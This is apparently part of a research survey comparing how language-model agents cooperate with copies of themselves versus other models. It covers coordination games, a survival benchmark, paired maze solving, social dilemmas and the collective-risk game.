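The main weakness of the rules is that they don't distinguish between a convention that an agent assumes and one that the partners have just established. The repeated game shows this. Two players who see how the first round ends can agree on a meaning for the signals and use it in the other nine rounds. Both models did this fairly well without the rules, but with the rules they took the safe option in every round and lost a large part of their score. Hayler and colleagues point out that off-belief learning would have the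 same problem, because it ignores the reasons behind a partner's earlier moves. They still consider too much caution better than relying on conventions that the partner may not share.

In a game where two players must cross a fragile bridge, the rules left each player waiting for the other to go first. For code agents, the rules raised the average score of pairs of different models in Cat and Dog from −0.51 to 4.46. In the symmetric version of Tiny Hanabi, they lowered it from 9.53 to 7.10, because they discouraged the alphabetical convention that nearly all the programs had shared.

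The researchers also had AI models search for better rules:

1. One model, GPT-5.4, proposes a change to the current rules.
2. A second model revises a set of existing programs so that they comply with the new rules.
3. The revised programs play each other, and the loop keeps the new rules if no earlier set does at least as well in every training game and better in one.

After 20 rounds with only two games, the loop produced one sentence, which tells the agent to prefer actions that would still make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner. This sentence improved Grok 4.1 Fast's results as a text agent more than the handwritten rules did, even though the loop had used only code agents. The gains were modest for programs from different models. Neither the sentence nor the handwritten rules helped text agents in a small form of Hanabi.

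All of this assumes that competing developers will adopt the same text. A general principle is less arbitrary than a shared codebook, but somebody still has to write it and persuade other developers to adopt it, and an agent may not follow it consistently.

### Longer tasks in ALEM

The games above isolate one decision, but in ALEM, a benchmark by Tessera and colleagues, three agents explore a survival world together for up to 10,000 steps. They gather materials, make tools, trade and fight, and each specialises as a warrior, forager or miner. At every step, an agent can send its teammates a message and update its own notes.

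The benchmark has two main scores, each a percentage of the maximum. The base score covers ordinary achievements. The coordination score covers jobs that need several agents, such as two hitting the same rock in the same step, or one finishing what another started shortly before. A model can do much better on one than on the other. At the hardest setting, teams of GPT-5.4 scored 11.8% on base tasks and 4.2% on coordination, while teams of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.8% on base tasks and 17.5% on coordination.

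Tessera and colleagues also tested six mixed teams and compared each team's scores with the average of its three models' scores in same-model teams. On average, the mixed teams scored 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination, where all six did worse, and 1.1 points higher on base tasks, where five did better. Two of the six contain the same three models in different roles, but counting them as one team would barely change the averages.

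The table shows each mixed team's coordination score next to the lowest, average and highest scores that its three models earned in same-model teams.

| Mixed team | Lowest | Average | Highest | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, 26B and 31B | 3.2 | 7.2 | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | 4.2 | 10.2 | 17.5 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6 27B | 4.2 | 9.6 | 17.5 | 7.4 |
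| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B | 4.2 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as warrior, Gemma 4 26B and 31B | 8.8 | 11.9 | 17.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as miner, Gemma 4 26B and 31B | 8.8 | 11.9 | 17.5 | 8.6 |

The gain on base tasks also depends on what the mixed team is compared with. Every mixed team's base score is above or close to the average of its members' same-model scores, but below its best member's same-model score. A developer who could use Gemini 3.1 Pro for every agent would do better on both scores than with any mixed team that included it.

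Messages mattered far more for coordination than for ordinary tasks. When the researchers removed them, the coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 for Gemini teams and from 8.8 to 3.8 for Gemma 4 31B teams, while base scores changed little. The two models also wrote different messages, with 36% of Gemini's dealing with timing compared with 22% of Gemma's. Gemini's private notes contained an ordered plan 69% of the time, compared with 33% for Gemma, whose notes at the hardest setting mostly repeated the current situation. Tessera and colleagues suggest that mismatched plans and ways of communicating may explain why mixed teams coordinate badly, but they did not test this directly.

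### Solving mazes in pairs

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave two agents a map of the same six-by-six maze, each with about half the squares hidden. Together the maps showed everything. The agents had to agree on every move and could describe the maze however they liked. A third model then read the conversation and extracted the route. The score is

(a − b) / a

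where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A finished maze scores 1.

Most of the 32 models did worse solving the maze with a copy than alone with both maps. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39 and finished only 1% of their mazes. Part of the problem was how to describe the maze. In one conversation, nothing had made two copies of Grok 3 agree on a coordinate format in advance, and the first gave the row before the column while the second gave the column before the row. The start and the goal, (1,1) and (5,5), read the same either way, so the mismatch wasn't obvious.

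The strongest models had little trouble with the mazes. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when working with copies of itself, and its few recorded failures came from the grading software. A developer testing a current model would need harder mazes to see a gap.

The table shows some of the mixed pairs, with the stronger model first, except in the last row, where the two are about equal.

| Pair | First model with its copy | Second model with its copy | Mixed, first model starts | Mixed, second model starts |
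|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Grok 3 Mini, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Grok 3 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Most pairs did better when the stronger model started. When o3 opened a conversation, it listed the squares it could see, explained its coordinates and asked about the missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini then adopted the same format. When GPT-4.1 mini opened with a vague proposal to move right, o3 partly imitated that style and planned only a step or two ahead.

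The researchers confirmed that the opening matters by swapping models in the middle of a conversation. When o3 wrote only the first message and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rest, the copies did much better than without it. Bringing o3 in after the copies had exchanged several messages helped less. GPT-4.1 mini's score with its copies therefore underestimates what it can do with a partner that explains itself well, because its copies never write such an opening.

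Using labels from two AI graders, Davidson and colleagues also estimated that the odds of any disagreement were 40% lower between copies than between different models, after adjusting for model strength and company. Disagreement can help catch mistakes. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its own map and Grok 3 Mini corrected it.

### Comparing the results

Mixed teams coordinated worse than the average of their models in ALEM. In the mazes, mixed pairs did about as well overall as the average of their two models' scores when paired with copies of themselves. Averaged over which model starts, about half of the 33 mixed pairs scored above that baseline, and the mean difference was only about 0.01.

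Mixed teams also did reasonably well in Hanabi. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, teams of Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini scored between the two models' own averages. In the largest teams, Grok 3 Mini took only a fifth of the turns but raised the score by about 1.7 points. A proportional gain would have been about 0.7 points, a fifth of the 3.6-point average difference between the models.

The results seem to conflict partly because the studies used different baselines. The Hanabi study tested whether mixed teams scored between their two models, while Tessera and colleagues tested whether they reached the average. Three of the six ALEM teams scored between their two models but below the average.

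Differences in skill can also push a mixed team below the average of the same-model teams, even if its members understand each other perfectly. Suppose a job succeeds only if all three agents do their part, which they do independently with probabilities a, b and c. The mixed team succeeds with probability abc. The average for the three same-model teams is (a³ + b³ + c³)/3, which is never smaller than abc and is larger unless the three are equally skilled. With probabilities of 90%, 50% and 50%, the mixed team succeeds 23% of the time and the same-model teams average 33%.

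If the job needs only one agent to succeed, however, the same mixed team does better, succeeding 98% of the time compared with an average of 92% for the same-model teams. In ALEM, a team earns an achievement when any agent unlocks it, but coordination jobs need two or three agents to do their part. We would therefore expect teams of unequal agents to have lower coordination scores and higher base scores even without a mismatch in how they communicate.

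In this simple calculation, unequal skill can't push a team below the score its weakest model gets with copies of itself. Three ALEM teams did score lower than that, two of them by only 0.5 and 0.2 points. The third, with Gemini as warrior, scored 5.0, while its weakest model scored 8.8 with copies. That is the best evidence for a real mismatch, but it comes from one arrangement of roles, and the same three models scored 8.6 in another. A fairer comparison would average over all six ways of assigning the roles.

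The tasks also differ in what agents can do about a misunderstanding. In Cat and Dog, agents have a single signal and cannot ask what it means, so a mismatch usually makes them lose the game. In the mazes, they can talk for up to 50 turns and have to agree before each move, which gives them time to find the problem. ALEM also allows messages, but a plan can still fail if its timing is off by one step.

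This account explains Hanabi less well, because players communicate only through hints. The scoring may partly explain the good result. The study let teams that lost all their lives keep their points, whereas the usual rule gives them zero, so a misread hint late in the game had little effect on the score. Hayler and colleagues used a small version with nine cards to place and only one life. Most failures there came from mismatched assumptions about hints, and the models fell well short of the 7.7 points that a reinforcement-learning method achieves. Low skill may also have hidden the effect of conventions in the larger game. Both models often lost track of what the players knew, and a misunderstanding lowers the score less when players already make many ordinary mistakes.

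Some of the differences may be noise. Each mixed team in ALEM played 10 worlds, and the all-Gemma team played 20. Four of the six comparisons rely on the same score for Gemini. If that score were 4 points too high, about the limit of its confidence interval, each of those four baselines would fall by 1.3 points, which would shrink the coordination losses but not remove them. The Hanabi study used a single pair of models and 10 games per team size. The mazes provide the most data, with at least 50 conversations for each pair and order.

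The maze data also suggest that models work together better when they come from the same company. Claude Sonnet 4's score with its copies is unreliable because the copies sometimes split up to explore, and the grading software couldn't follow them. With that model excluded, mixed pairs from one company score about 0.02 above the average of their two models' scores with their own copies, and pairs from different companies score about 0.05 below it. In ALEM, the all-Gemma team had the smallest coordination loss. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that models from one company share some habits.

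None of these experiments fully reproduces an encounter between agents built independently, because every model within an experiment ran on the same software with the same kind of instructions, whereas real developers write their own. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, o4-mini discarded cards only when it had run out of hints if given a short prompt, but it discarded more often when given a longer prompt with strategic advice. Two products built on the same model could therefore play quite differently, and the members of the mixed teams in these studies were probably more alike than independently built agents would be.

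### Training models in teams of their copies

The conventions in this section came from general training. That may change if companies train their models specifically to work in teams. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that they would, arguing that working in parallel saves too much time to ignore and that coordination learned by trial and error would replace handwritten roles for subagents. Moonshot AI has since trained Kimi K2.5 to direct its own subagents.

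The lever game gives a reason to expect that training with copies would produce private conventions. If the reward depends only on how well copies do together, training strengthens whatever they happen to agree on. In Cat and Dog, Gemini 3 Pro's copies already score 10 by using the light to signal a cat, while removing the wall would score 5, so training would reinforce the light convention. Grok 4.1 Fast has no working code, and training would strongly reward developing one, since its self-play score could rise from −0.75 to 10. But if half of its later partners used the opposite code, its average score with later partners would be 0, compared with 5 for removing the wall.

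Language models also start with much more in common than the agents in the lever game. Driving agents that began with human data stayed compatible through self-play, perhaps because the data strongly steered every run in the same direction. A shared language could likewise keep messages between agents compatible, especially if training penalises messages that people can't read. Agents that can talk freely can also explain what they mean, so they may have little need for a private code. The risk that they develop one is greater where they have reason to keep messages few or short, or where a team works together long enough for abbreviations to become useful.

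Direct evidence would come from models trained by playing with copies of themselves and then tested with other models. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* offers partial evidence. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on Hanabi moves from o3's games, with another model's ratings as the reward. In same-model teams, its score rose by 7.5 points, to about 12. Teams of ten copies also improved at a game in which their guesses must add up to a hidden number, winning about 72% of games, up from 61%. But the model learned from recorded games, not by playing with copies, and the researchers didn't pair it with other models afterwards. The gains could therefore reflect either a general skill or habits that only its copies share.

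A developer could separate the two by training the same starting model several times, each time in teams of its own copies and with a different random seed. If scores rise for teams from the same run but stay flat or fall for teams that mix models from different runs, the training has probably produced private conventions. Pairing the models with other companies' models, before and after training, would show whether the new habits also make them worse at working with unfamiliar partners.

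## Cooperation when interests conflict

In Hanabi, the mazes and ALEM, the agents shared a goal, so a poor result meant they lacked skill or failed to coordinate. In a social dilemma, an agent can also do badly because its partner gains by not cooperating. How well the agent does then depends on how it responds to a partner that doesn't cooperate, and testing it against copies of itself won't show this if the copies always cooperate.

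The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. In a single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Over many rounds with the same partner, cooperating can earn a player more because each can respond to what the other did before.

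### Policies that look the same among copies

If an agent plays ten rounds with a copy of itself and both always cooperate, earning 3 points each per round, each scores 30. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used the same payoffs in tournaments between language models and classic strategies. Two of those strategies would also score 30 against copies of themselves. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's last move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for the rest of the game. An agent that always cooperates would score 30 too.

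The policies differ only with other partners. The last column below is for a partner who plays tit-for-tat but defects once by mistake, in round three.

| Policy | With a copy | With a constant defector | With a partner who slips once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 27 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 26 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 9 | 17 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 14 |

Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat earns nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the other nine. With the partner who slips, it responds to the mistake by defecting, and the two then take turns defecting until the game ends. Grim trigger never returns to cooperation, so it scores 13 points less than it does among copies.

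A fixed policy for ten rounds must specify a move for every sequence of partner moves it might have seen. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 such sequences, including the empty one before round one. A game between cooperating copies passes through only ten of them, so the agent's response to the other 1,013 remains unknown. Language models choose partly at random, so their copies may occasionally defect and reveal a little more, but some models cooperate with copies in every round of every run.

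The unknown part of the policy, how the agent responds to defection, affects both players' earnings. If one partner in five always defects and the rest play tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates averages 24 points and a tit-for-tat agent averages 25.8. A defector earns 50 points against the agent that always cooperates and 14 against the tit-for-tat agent, so unconditional cooperators help defectors spread if people tend to adopt the agents that earn the most.

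Group results can also hide individual policies. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language models with people in a repeated dilemma on a network. The models could reproduce the human groups' overall cooperation without fully reproducing how individual people adjusted to their neighbours.

### The collective-risk game

Huynh and colleagues compared copies, scripted partners and mixed groups in the six-player game introduced earlier. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds, seeing everyone's contributions after each round. If the pool ends below 120, all players lose their remaining units with probability p, which the researchers varied.

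If everyone pays 2 per round, the group reaches exactly 120 and each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep 40 · (1 − p). These amounts are equal at p = 50%, so a group does best to pay nothing when the risk is lower than that and to pay exactly enough to reach the target when it is higher.

The best outcome for the group isn't always stable. Unless catastrophe is certain, it is an equilibrium for nobody to pay, because one player can't raise 120 alone and would only lose money by trying. A group that reaches exactly 120 is also in equilibrium if no player has to pay more than 40p. A player who owes x keeps 40 − x by paying and can expect 40 · (1 − p) by paying nothing, so paying is worthwhile only if x is at most 40p. Within any group, players who pay less end up with more, since everyone faces the same catastrophe.

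The researchers tested five models from different companies: Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They ran 3,950 games:

- 550 among copies, at eleven risk levels from 0 to 100%;
- 900 more among copies, with a changed prompt, a changed setting or added questions;
- 1,000 with one model and five scripted partners;
- 1,500 with two models in the same group.

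### Payments among copies

The table covers the 550 basic games. Payoffs are averages over all eleven risk levels, and the best possible average is 25.5.

| Model | Paid per player at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
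| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

All the models except Grok 4.20 paid about 20 units per player at every positive risk level. Their average payments below and above 50% risk differed by at most 0.2 units. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules were much more sensitive to risk. They reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

A very cautious player might pay 20 units even at 10% risk. But neither caution nor concern for others can explain paying at zero risk, because the money then helps nobody. Only GPT-5.6 Luna stopped paying at zero risk.

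The prompt could be partly responsible. In it, the researchers called the pool a "climate account", said that the group must reach the target and never told the players what to aim for. Neutral wording alone changed little. When the researchers also told the models that only their own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's payments at zero risk fell from 18.0 to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. Both models still paid about 20 at 10% risk. With both changes, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid much less at 10% risk (7.7) than at 90% (20.1).

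In separate calls, the researchers asked the models whether paying 2 every round and reaching the target would earn more on average than paying nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly all 90 times, changing its answer as the risk rose. But in the same games, the player that answered paid only slightly more at 90% risk (21.4 units) than at 10% (20.2). The question supplied the two outcomes to compare, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model knew its best response during play.

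All of these results came from groups of copies. A developer can therefore use copies to test whether an agent responds to changes in the stakes, but testing whether it responds to other players requires different players.

### Scripted partners

In each of the next 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners and was not told that they were scripted. All five followed the same rule, which was to always pay 0, always pay 2, always pay 4 or copy the group's average. In practice, partners who copied the average always paid 2, and the models treated them almost exactly like partners scripted to pay 2.

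With partners who always pay 0 or always pay 4, the model's payments can't change the outcome, so its best response is to pay nothing. With partners who pay 2, its best response is to pay nothing when the risk is below 50% and 20 units when it is above. The table shows each model's average total payment, and the last two columns show how much of that total the model paid after the outcome could no longer change.

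| Model | Partners pay 0 | Partners pay 2 | Partners pay 4 | Paid too late, partners pay 0 | Paid too late, partners pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

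The models paid something in all 500 games where paying nothing was the best response. They played optimally in only 186 of the 1,000 games overall, and in each of those the best response happened to be the model's usual payment of 20 units.

This standard is too strict for the early rounds, because an agent that doesn't know its partners may reasonably pay to see what they do. The late payments are better evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped paying once payments could no longer help, while Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept paying. Some of this waste may come from arithmetic errors, since the prompt listed every payment but not the running total.

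The title of Huynh and colleagues' *Cooperation Without Adaptation* fits only some of the results. The type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments for every model except Grok 4.20, while risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna made rough adjustments for their partners but hardly any for the risk. Qwen3-235B adapted in the wrong direction, paying the most to partners who paid nothing. Grok 4.20's payments depended mainly on its own first move. It opened with 4 in about half of its games and usually kept repeating its first payment.

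When grouped with copies of themselves at moderate risk, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna both pay about 20 units. But when their partners pay 4, GPT-5.6 Luna pays less than half as much as Gemini. This pair illustrates the researchers' conclusion that cooperation among copies is not evidence that an agent can adapt.

### One different player in the group

The researchers formed mixed groups from every pair of models, with one to five players of the first model and the rest of the second, and tested them at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. Overall, the mixed groups reached the target in 74% of games, almost the same as the 76% for same-model groups at the same risks.

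The average hides large changes in both directions. Groups of Gemini copies reached the target in all 60 games at these risks, but in only 11 of 30 when one Qwen3-235B player replaced a copy. The table shows how the same replacement affected four models. Payoffs are for the named model at 90% risk.

| Model | Success, six copies | Success, five and one Qwen3-235B | Payoff, six copies | Payoff, five and one Qwen3-235B |
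|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 60 of 60 | 11 of 30 | 20.0 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47 of 60 | 9 of 30 | 16.4 | 7.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

Gemini's groups failed because a single missed payment was enough to put the target out of reach. If all six players pay 2 for nine rounds, the pool stands at 108 and needs 2 more from each player to reach 120. In that position, Qwen3-235B paid nothing 92% of the time, so the group usually finished at 118. If Qwen3-235B had paid 2 instead of nothing in the last round, and everyone else had played the same, 298 of the 323 failed mixed groups that included it would have succeeded.

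Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to pay slightly more than its share. When it plays with copies of itself, the extra payments are a small waste, and a test against copies at 90% risk would rank Gemini first. But if the group includes one Qwen3-235B player, the extra payments cover the shortfall, and Claude Haiku 4.5 earns about twice as much as Gemini.

One generous player can also be enough for a group to reach its target. Copies of Qwen3-235B all stopped paying in the last round, and groups made up only of these copies missed the 120-unit target in all 60 games. Five copies typically pay 90 units in total, so a sixth player has to pay the other 30. Grok 4.20 often pays that much, and groups of five copies and one Grok 4.20 player succeeded in 25 of 30 games. When the sixth player was Claude Haiku 4.5, which paid about 21 units, the groups succeeded in 7.

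At 90% risk, the rescued Qwen3-235B players earned 13.5 each in the mixed group, compared with 2.2 among copies. Grok 4.20 earned 8.8, compared with 2.6 among its copies, where everyone overpays. Testing against copies underestimated what both models would earn in this group, even though one was exploiting the other.

Other models also took advantage of Grok 4.20. GPT-5.6 Luna paid 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok 4.20 players, compared with 19.1 when grouped with five copies of any other model. At 90% risk, it earned 30.6 in the Grok 4.20 group, almost twice what it earned among copies of itself.

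Mixing models did not always lower the success rate. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini missed the target once in 150 games. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna together succeeded in 91% of games, about the average of their success rates among copies. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in only 73%, which is below both models' rates among copies. These three results would have been hard to predict from the models' self-play scores.

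The researchers tested mixed groups with only one prompt, so the failures may depend on its wording. In same-model groups, Qwen3-235B paid 34.7 units per player and began to reach the target when they removed two phrases that hinted at an equal split. Grok 4.20 paid only 20.6 under another wording. With a different prompt, Qwen3-235B might not have made Gemini's groups fail, and Grok 4.20 might not have helped Qwen3-235B's succeed.

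The study also ran only ten games per condition, so each result out of 30 combines three risk levels. Players of the same model were in adjacent positions, so the effect of the mix is hard to separate from the effect of position. The researchers limit their conclusions to these five models, one game and English prompts. Within those limits, the drop from 60 successes in 60 games to 11 in 30 is too large to be due to chance.

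### Which model spreads

The mix of agents can change if people switch to models that earn more. Huynh and colleagues used the measured payoffs to calculate where this would lead. In their calculation, an agent compares its average payoff with that of another agent chosen at random. If the other earns Δ more, the agent adopts the other's model with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Occasionally a new model enters the population, and it either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. Each model's result is the long-run share of time that it makes up the whole population.

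In a population of six, where everyone plays in one group, Qwen3-235B had the largest share at every risk level. Its share at 90% risk was 47%. Groups chosen by this process would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if each model were equally common. In a population of 30, with groups formed at random, Gemini took over nearly the whole population at 50% and 90% risk. Qwen3-235B still won at 10% risk, where reaching the target isn't worth the cost.

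The payoffs at 90% risk explain the difference. A lone Qwen3-235B player beside five Gemini players earns 9.5, and they earn 9.2. It has ruined the result for everyone, itself included, but it is slightly ahead of every agent it can be compared with. In a population of 30 with one Qwen3-235B agent, a Gemini agent has that agent in its group only 5 times in 29. Gemini agents then average

(5/29) · 9.2 + (24/29) · 20 ≈ 18.1

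which is far more than 9.5. A slightly larger population is enough to change the winner, with the switch coming at seven agents for 90% risk and eight for 50%.

Gemini's strong result among copies mattered in the larger population because, once Gemini became common, most of its groups contained few or no agents from other models. Before that, its success depended on which other models were available. When the researchers left Gemini out, GPT-5.6 Luna won in the larger population at moderate and high risk. When they made agents less sensitive to differences in payoff, no model made up more than about a third of the six-agent population in the long run.

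These are calculations from recorded games, and no model learned or changed during them. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) examined much larger groups and found that average payoffs collapsed as the share of selfish agents grew, faster for some models than for others.

### A small model that ends cooperation

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, paired models of different sizes in a 50-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They used four older open models: Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion.

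When the models had to answer with only a move and no reasoning, the three larger ones cooperated with their copies in every round of every run. Llama-3-8B cooperated with its copies only about 2% of the time. All pairings of two different larger models also kept up full cooperation, but those with Llama-3-8B all quickly fell into mutual defection.

The pairings of large models are another case in which models do as well with each other as with copies of themselves. The worked example predicts this, since two policies that never defect first play together exactly as copies do. For the same reason, the result doesn't show whether the large models' cooperation is conditional, but the games with Llama-3-8B do.

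Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured how far each pair's overall mix of moves was from constant defection, on a scale from 0 to 2. The pairs with Llama-3-8B averaged between 0.07 and 0.09. At that distance, the larger model could have cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds. It would earn at least roughly 47 points, compared with 150 against a copy of itself.

About 100 of the roughly 103 points lost were out of the larger model's control, because the best possible score against a partner who always defects is 50. Its response was a sensible defence, since continuing to cooperate would have earned it almost nothing and given Llama-3-8B close to 250 points. OpenAI's models lacked such a defence in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. They stayed highly cooperative, and in one tournament, where Google's Gemini did very well, the OpenAI agent died out.

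The defence would be less sensible if Llama-3-8B would have started cooperating in response to its partner's cooperation. A partner that kept cooperating for longer might have lost a few points early and earned 3 per round later. The experiment didn't include such a partner, so it can't rule this out, but Llama-3-8B always defected against copies of itself, which gives little reason to expect it.

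Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe defection as contagious in mixed populations, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Each game had two players and a separate history. The larger model stopped cooperating with the defector, but the experiment doesn't show that it would then defect against a third player who cooperated. The same defence could harm others in a group game such as the collective-risk game, where a player can't withhold payments from one defector without also hurting the other four players.

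The larger models' cooperation also depended partly on the names of the moves. When the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", cooperation among copies fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. A perfect score among copies in this game would therefore be a poor guide to a negotiation in which nobody uses those words. Asking the models to reason step by step also moved all three towards defection.

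### Forgiveness and changing partners

A good defence also has to end when the partner cooperates again. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured how often 25 models cooperated immediately after their opponent cooperated or defected. The figures combine ten games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
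|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The table clearly separates GPT-5 Nano, which nearly always defects, from models that respond to their opponents. Affonso also likens Claude Opus 4.6 to tit-for-tat and Gemini 3 Flash to grim trigger, because Gemini almost never cooperates right after a defection, but a tit-for-tat player wouldn't either. The two policies differ after an opponent has defected and then cooperated again, and these figures don't isolate that case. Testing the models with a scripted partner who defects once, as in the worked example, would distinguish the two policies.

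Sixteen of the models played every other model as well as copies of themselves. Most cooperated with the others about as often as with their copies, or less often. Affonso concludes that, for most models, cooperation among copies is an upper limit on cooperation with other models. A small gap between the two rates isn't necessarily a good sign, though, because a model that never cooperates has no gap.

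New model versions can also change the population a cooperative agent meets. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 50.3% of its moves and GPT-5 Mini in 6.3%. An agent that worked well with the first could need a much stronger defence against the second.

An agent can retaliate against a partner only if they meet again. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played four social dilemmas in every possible combination, with instructions to maximise their own points. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from full cooperation, the models averaged 0.07 when they played once and 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner. When partners changed every round and the models could see each new partner's recent moves, the average was 0.32. It fell to 0.23 when they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.

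*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different pattern. People cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with fixed partners and in 28.5% when partners changed, but most of the language models cooperated about as often in both conditions or more often with changing partners. The Qwen model it tested cooperated in every round of both conditions. The two studies disagree about how models respond to strangers. Neither compares groups of copies with mixed groups directly, so neither measures the size of the error in a test against copies.

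Tewolde and colleagues also tested two arrangements that make an agent less dependent on its partner's policy. In one, players can delegate their choice to a mediator, whose choice depends on how many players have delegated. In the other, they can agree to a binding contract with payments between players. The averages were 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how a contract can encourage cooperation. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 from defecting. Cooperation is then the better choice against any partner, so an agent no longer needs to know whether the other player is a copy, a reciprocator or a constant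 defector.

The agents still have to propose and accept a good contract, and some did this better than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned an average of 0.56 under contracts, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude was sometimes too generous to models that defected. In a simulated population where better-earning models became more common, those defectors became rarer, and Claude's average rose to 0.80.

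## Copies that make the same choice at the same time

The Qwen3-235B copies in the collective-risk game failed because they all stopped contributing at the same time. Copies with similar prompts and similar experience tend to make the same choice, whether it is good or bad. This helps them in tasks where they need to choose the same option, but hurts them when they need to spread out across different options.

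### Matching and spreading out with two options

Suppose two agents write parts of the same program without communicating. Each chooses one of two date formats, and the program works only if they choose the same one. Each then picks one of two bugs to fix, and they finish on time only if they pick different ones. The table shows their chances of success.

| How the agents choose | Same format | Different bugs |
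|---|---|---|
| Always identically | 100% | 0% |
| Independently, with both options equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| Two copies that each take option 1 90% of the time | 82% | 18% |
| One such copy and a model that takes option 2 90% of the time | 18% | 82% |

The two copies in the third row choose independently. They agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 because both have the same strong preference.

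Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, call this probability the agreement rate. If one model picks option k with probability p(k) and another with probability q(k), their agreement rate is Σ p(k) · q(k). The average of the two models' agreement rates with their own copies is higher than this by

½ · Σ [p(k) − q(k)]²

which is never negative. So a mixed pair can't match more often than the average of the two same-model pairs, as long as both models choose as they would with a copy.

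Ballestero and colleagues measured agreement among 16 models and 301 people. They asked 12 open questions, such as naming a city, and varied whether matching or differing answers earned a reward.

| Pair | Neither rewarded | Matching rewarded | Differing rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 58% | 72% | 27% |
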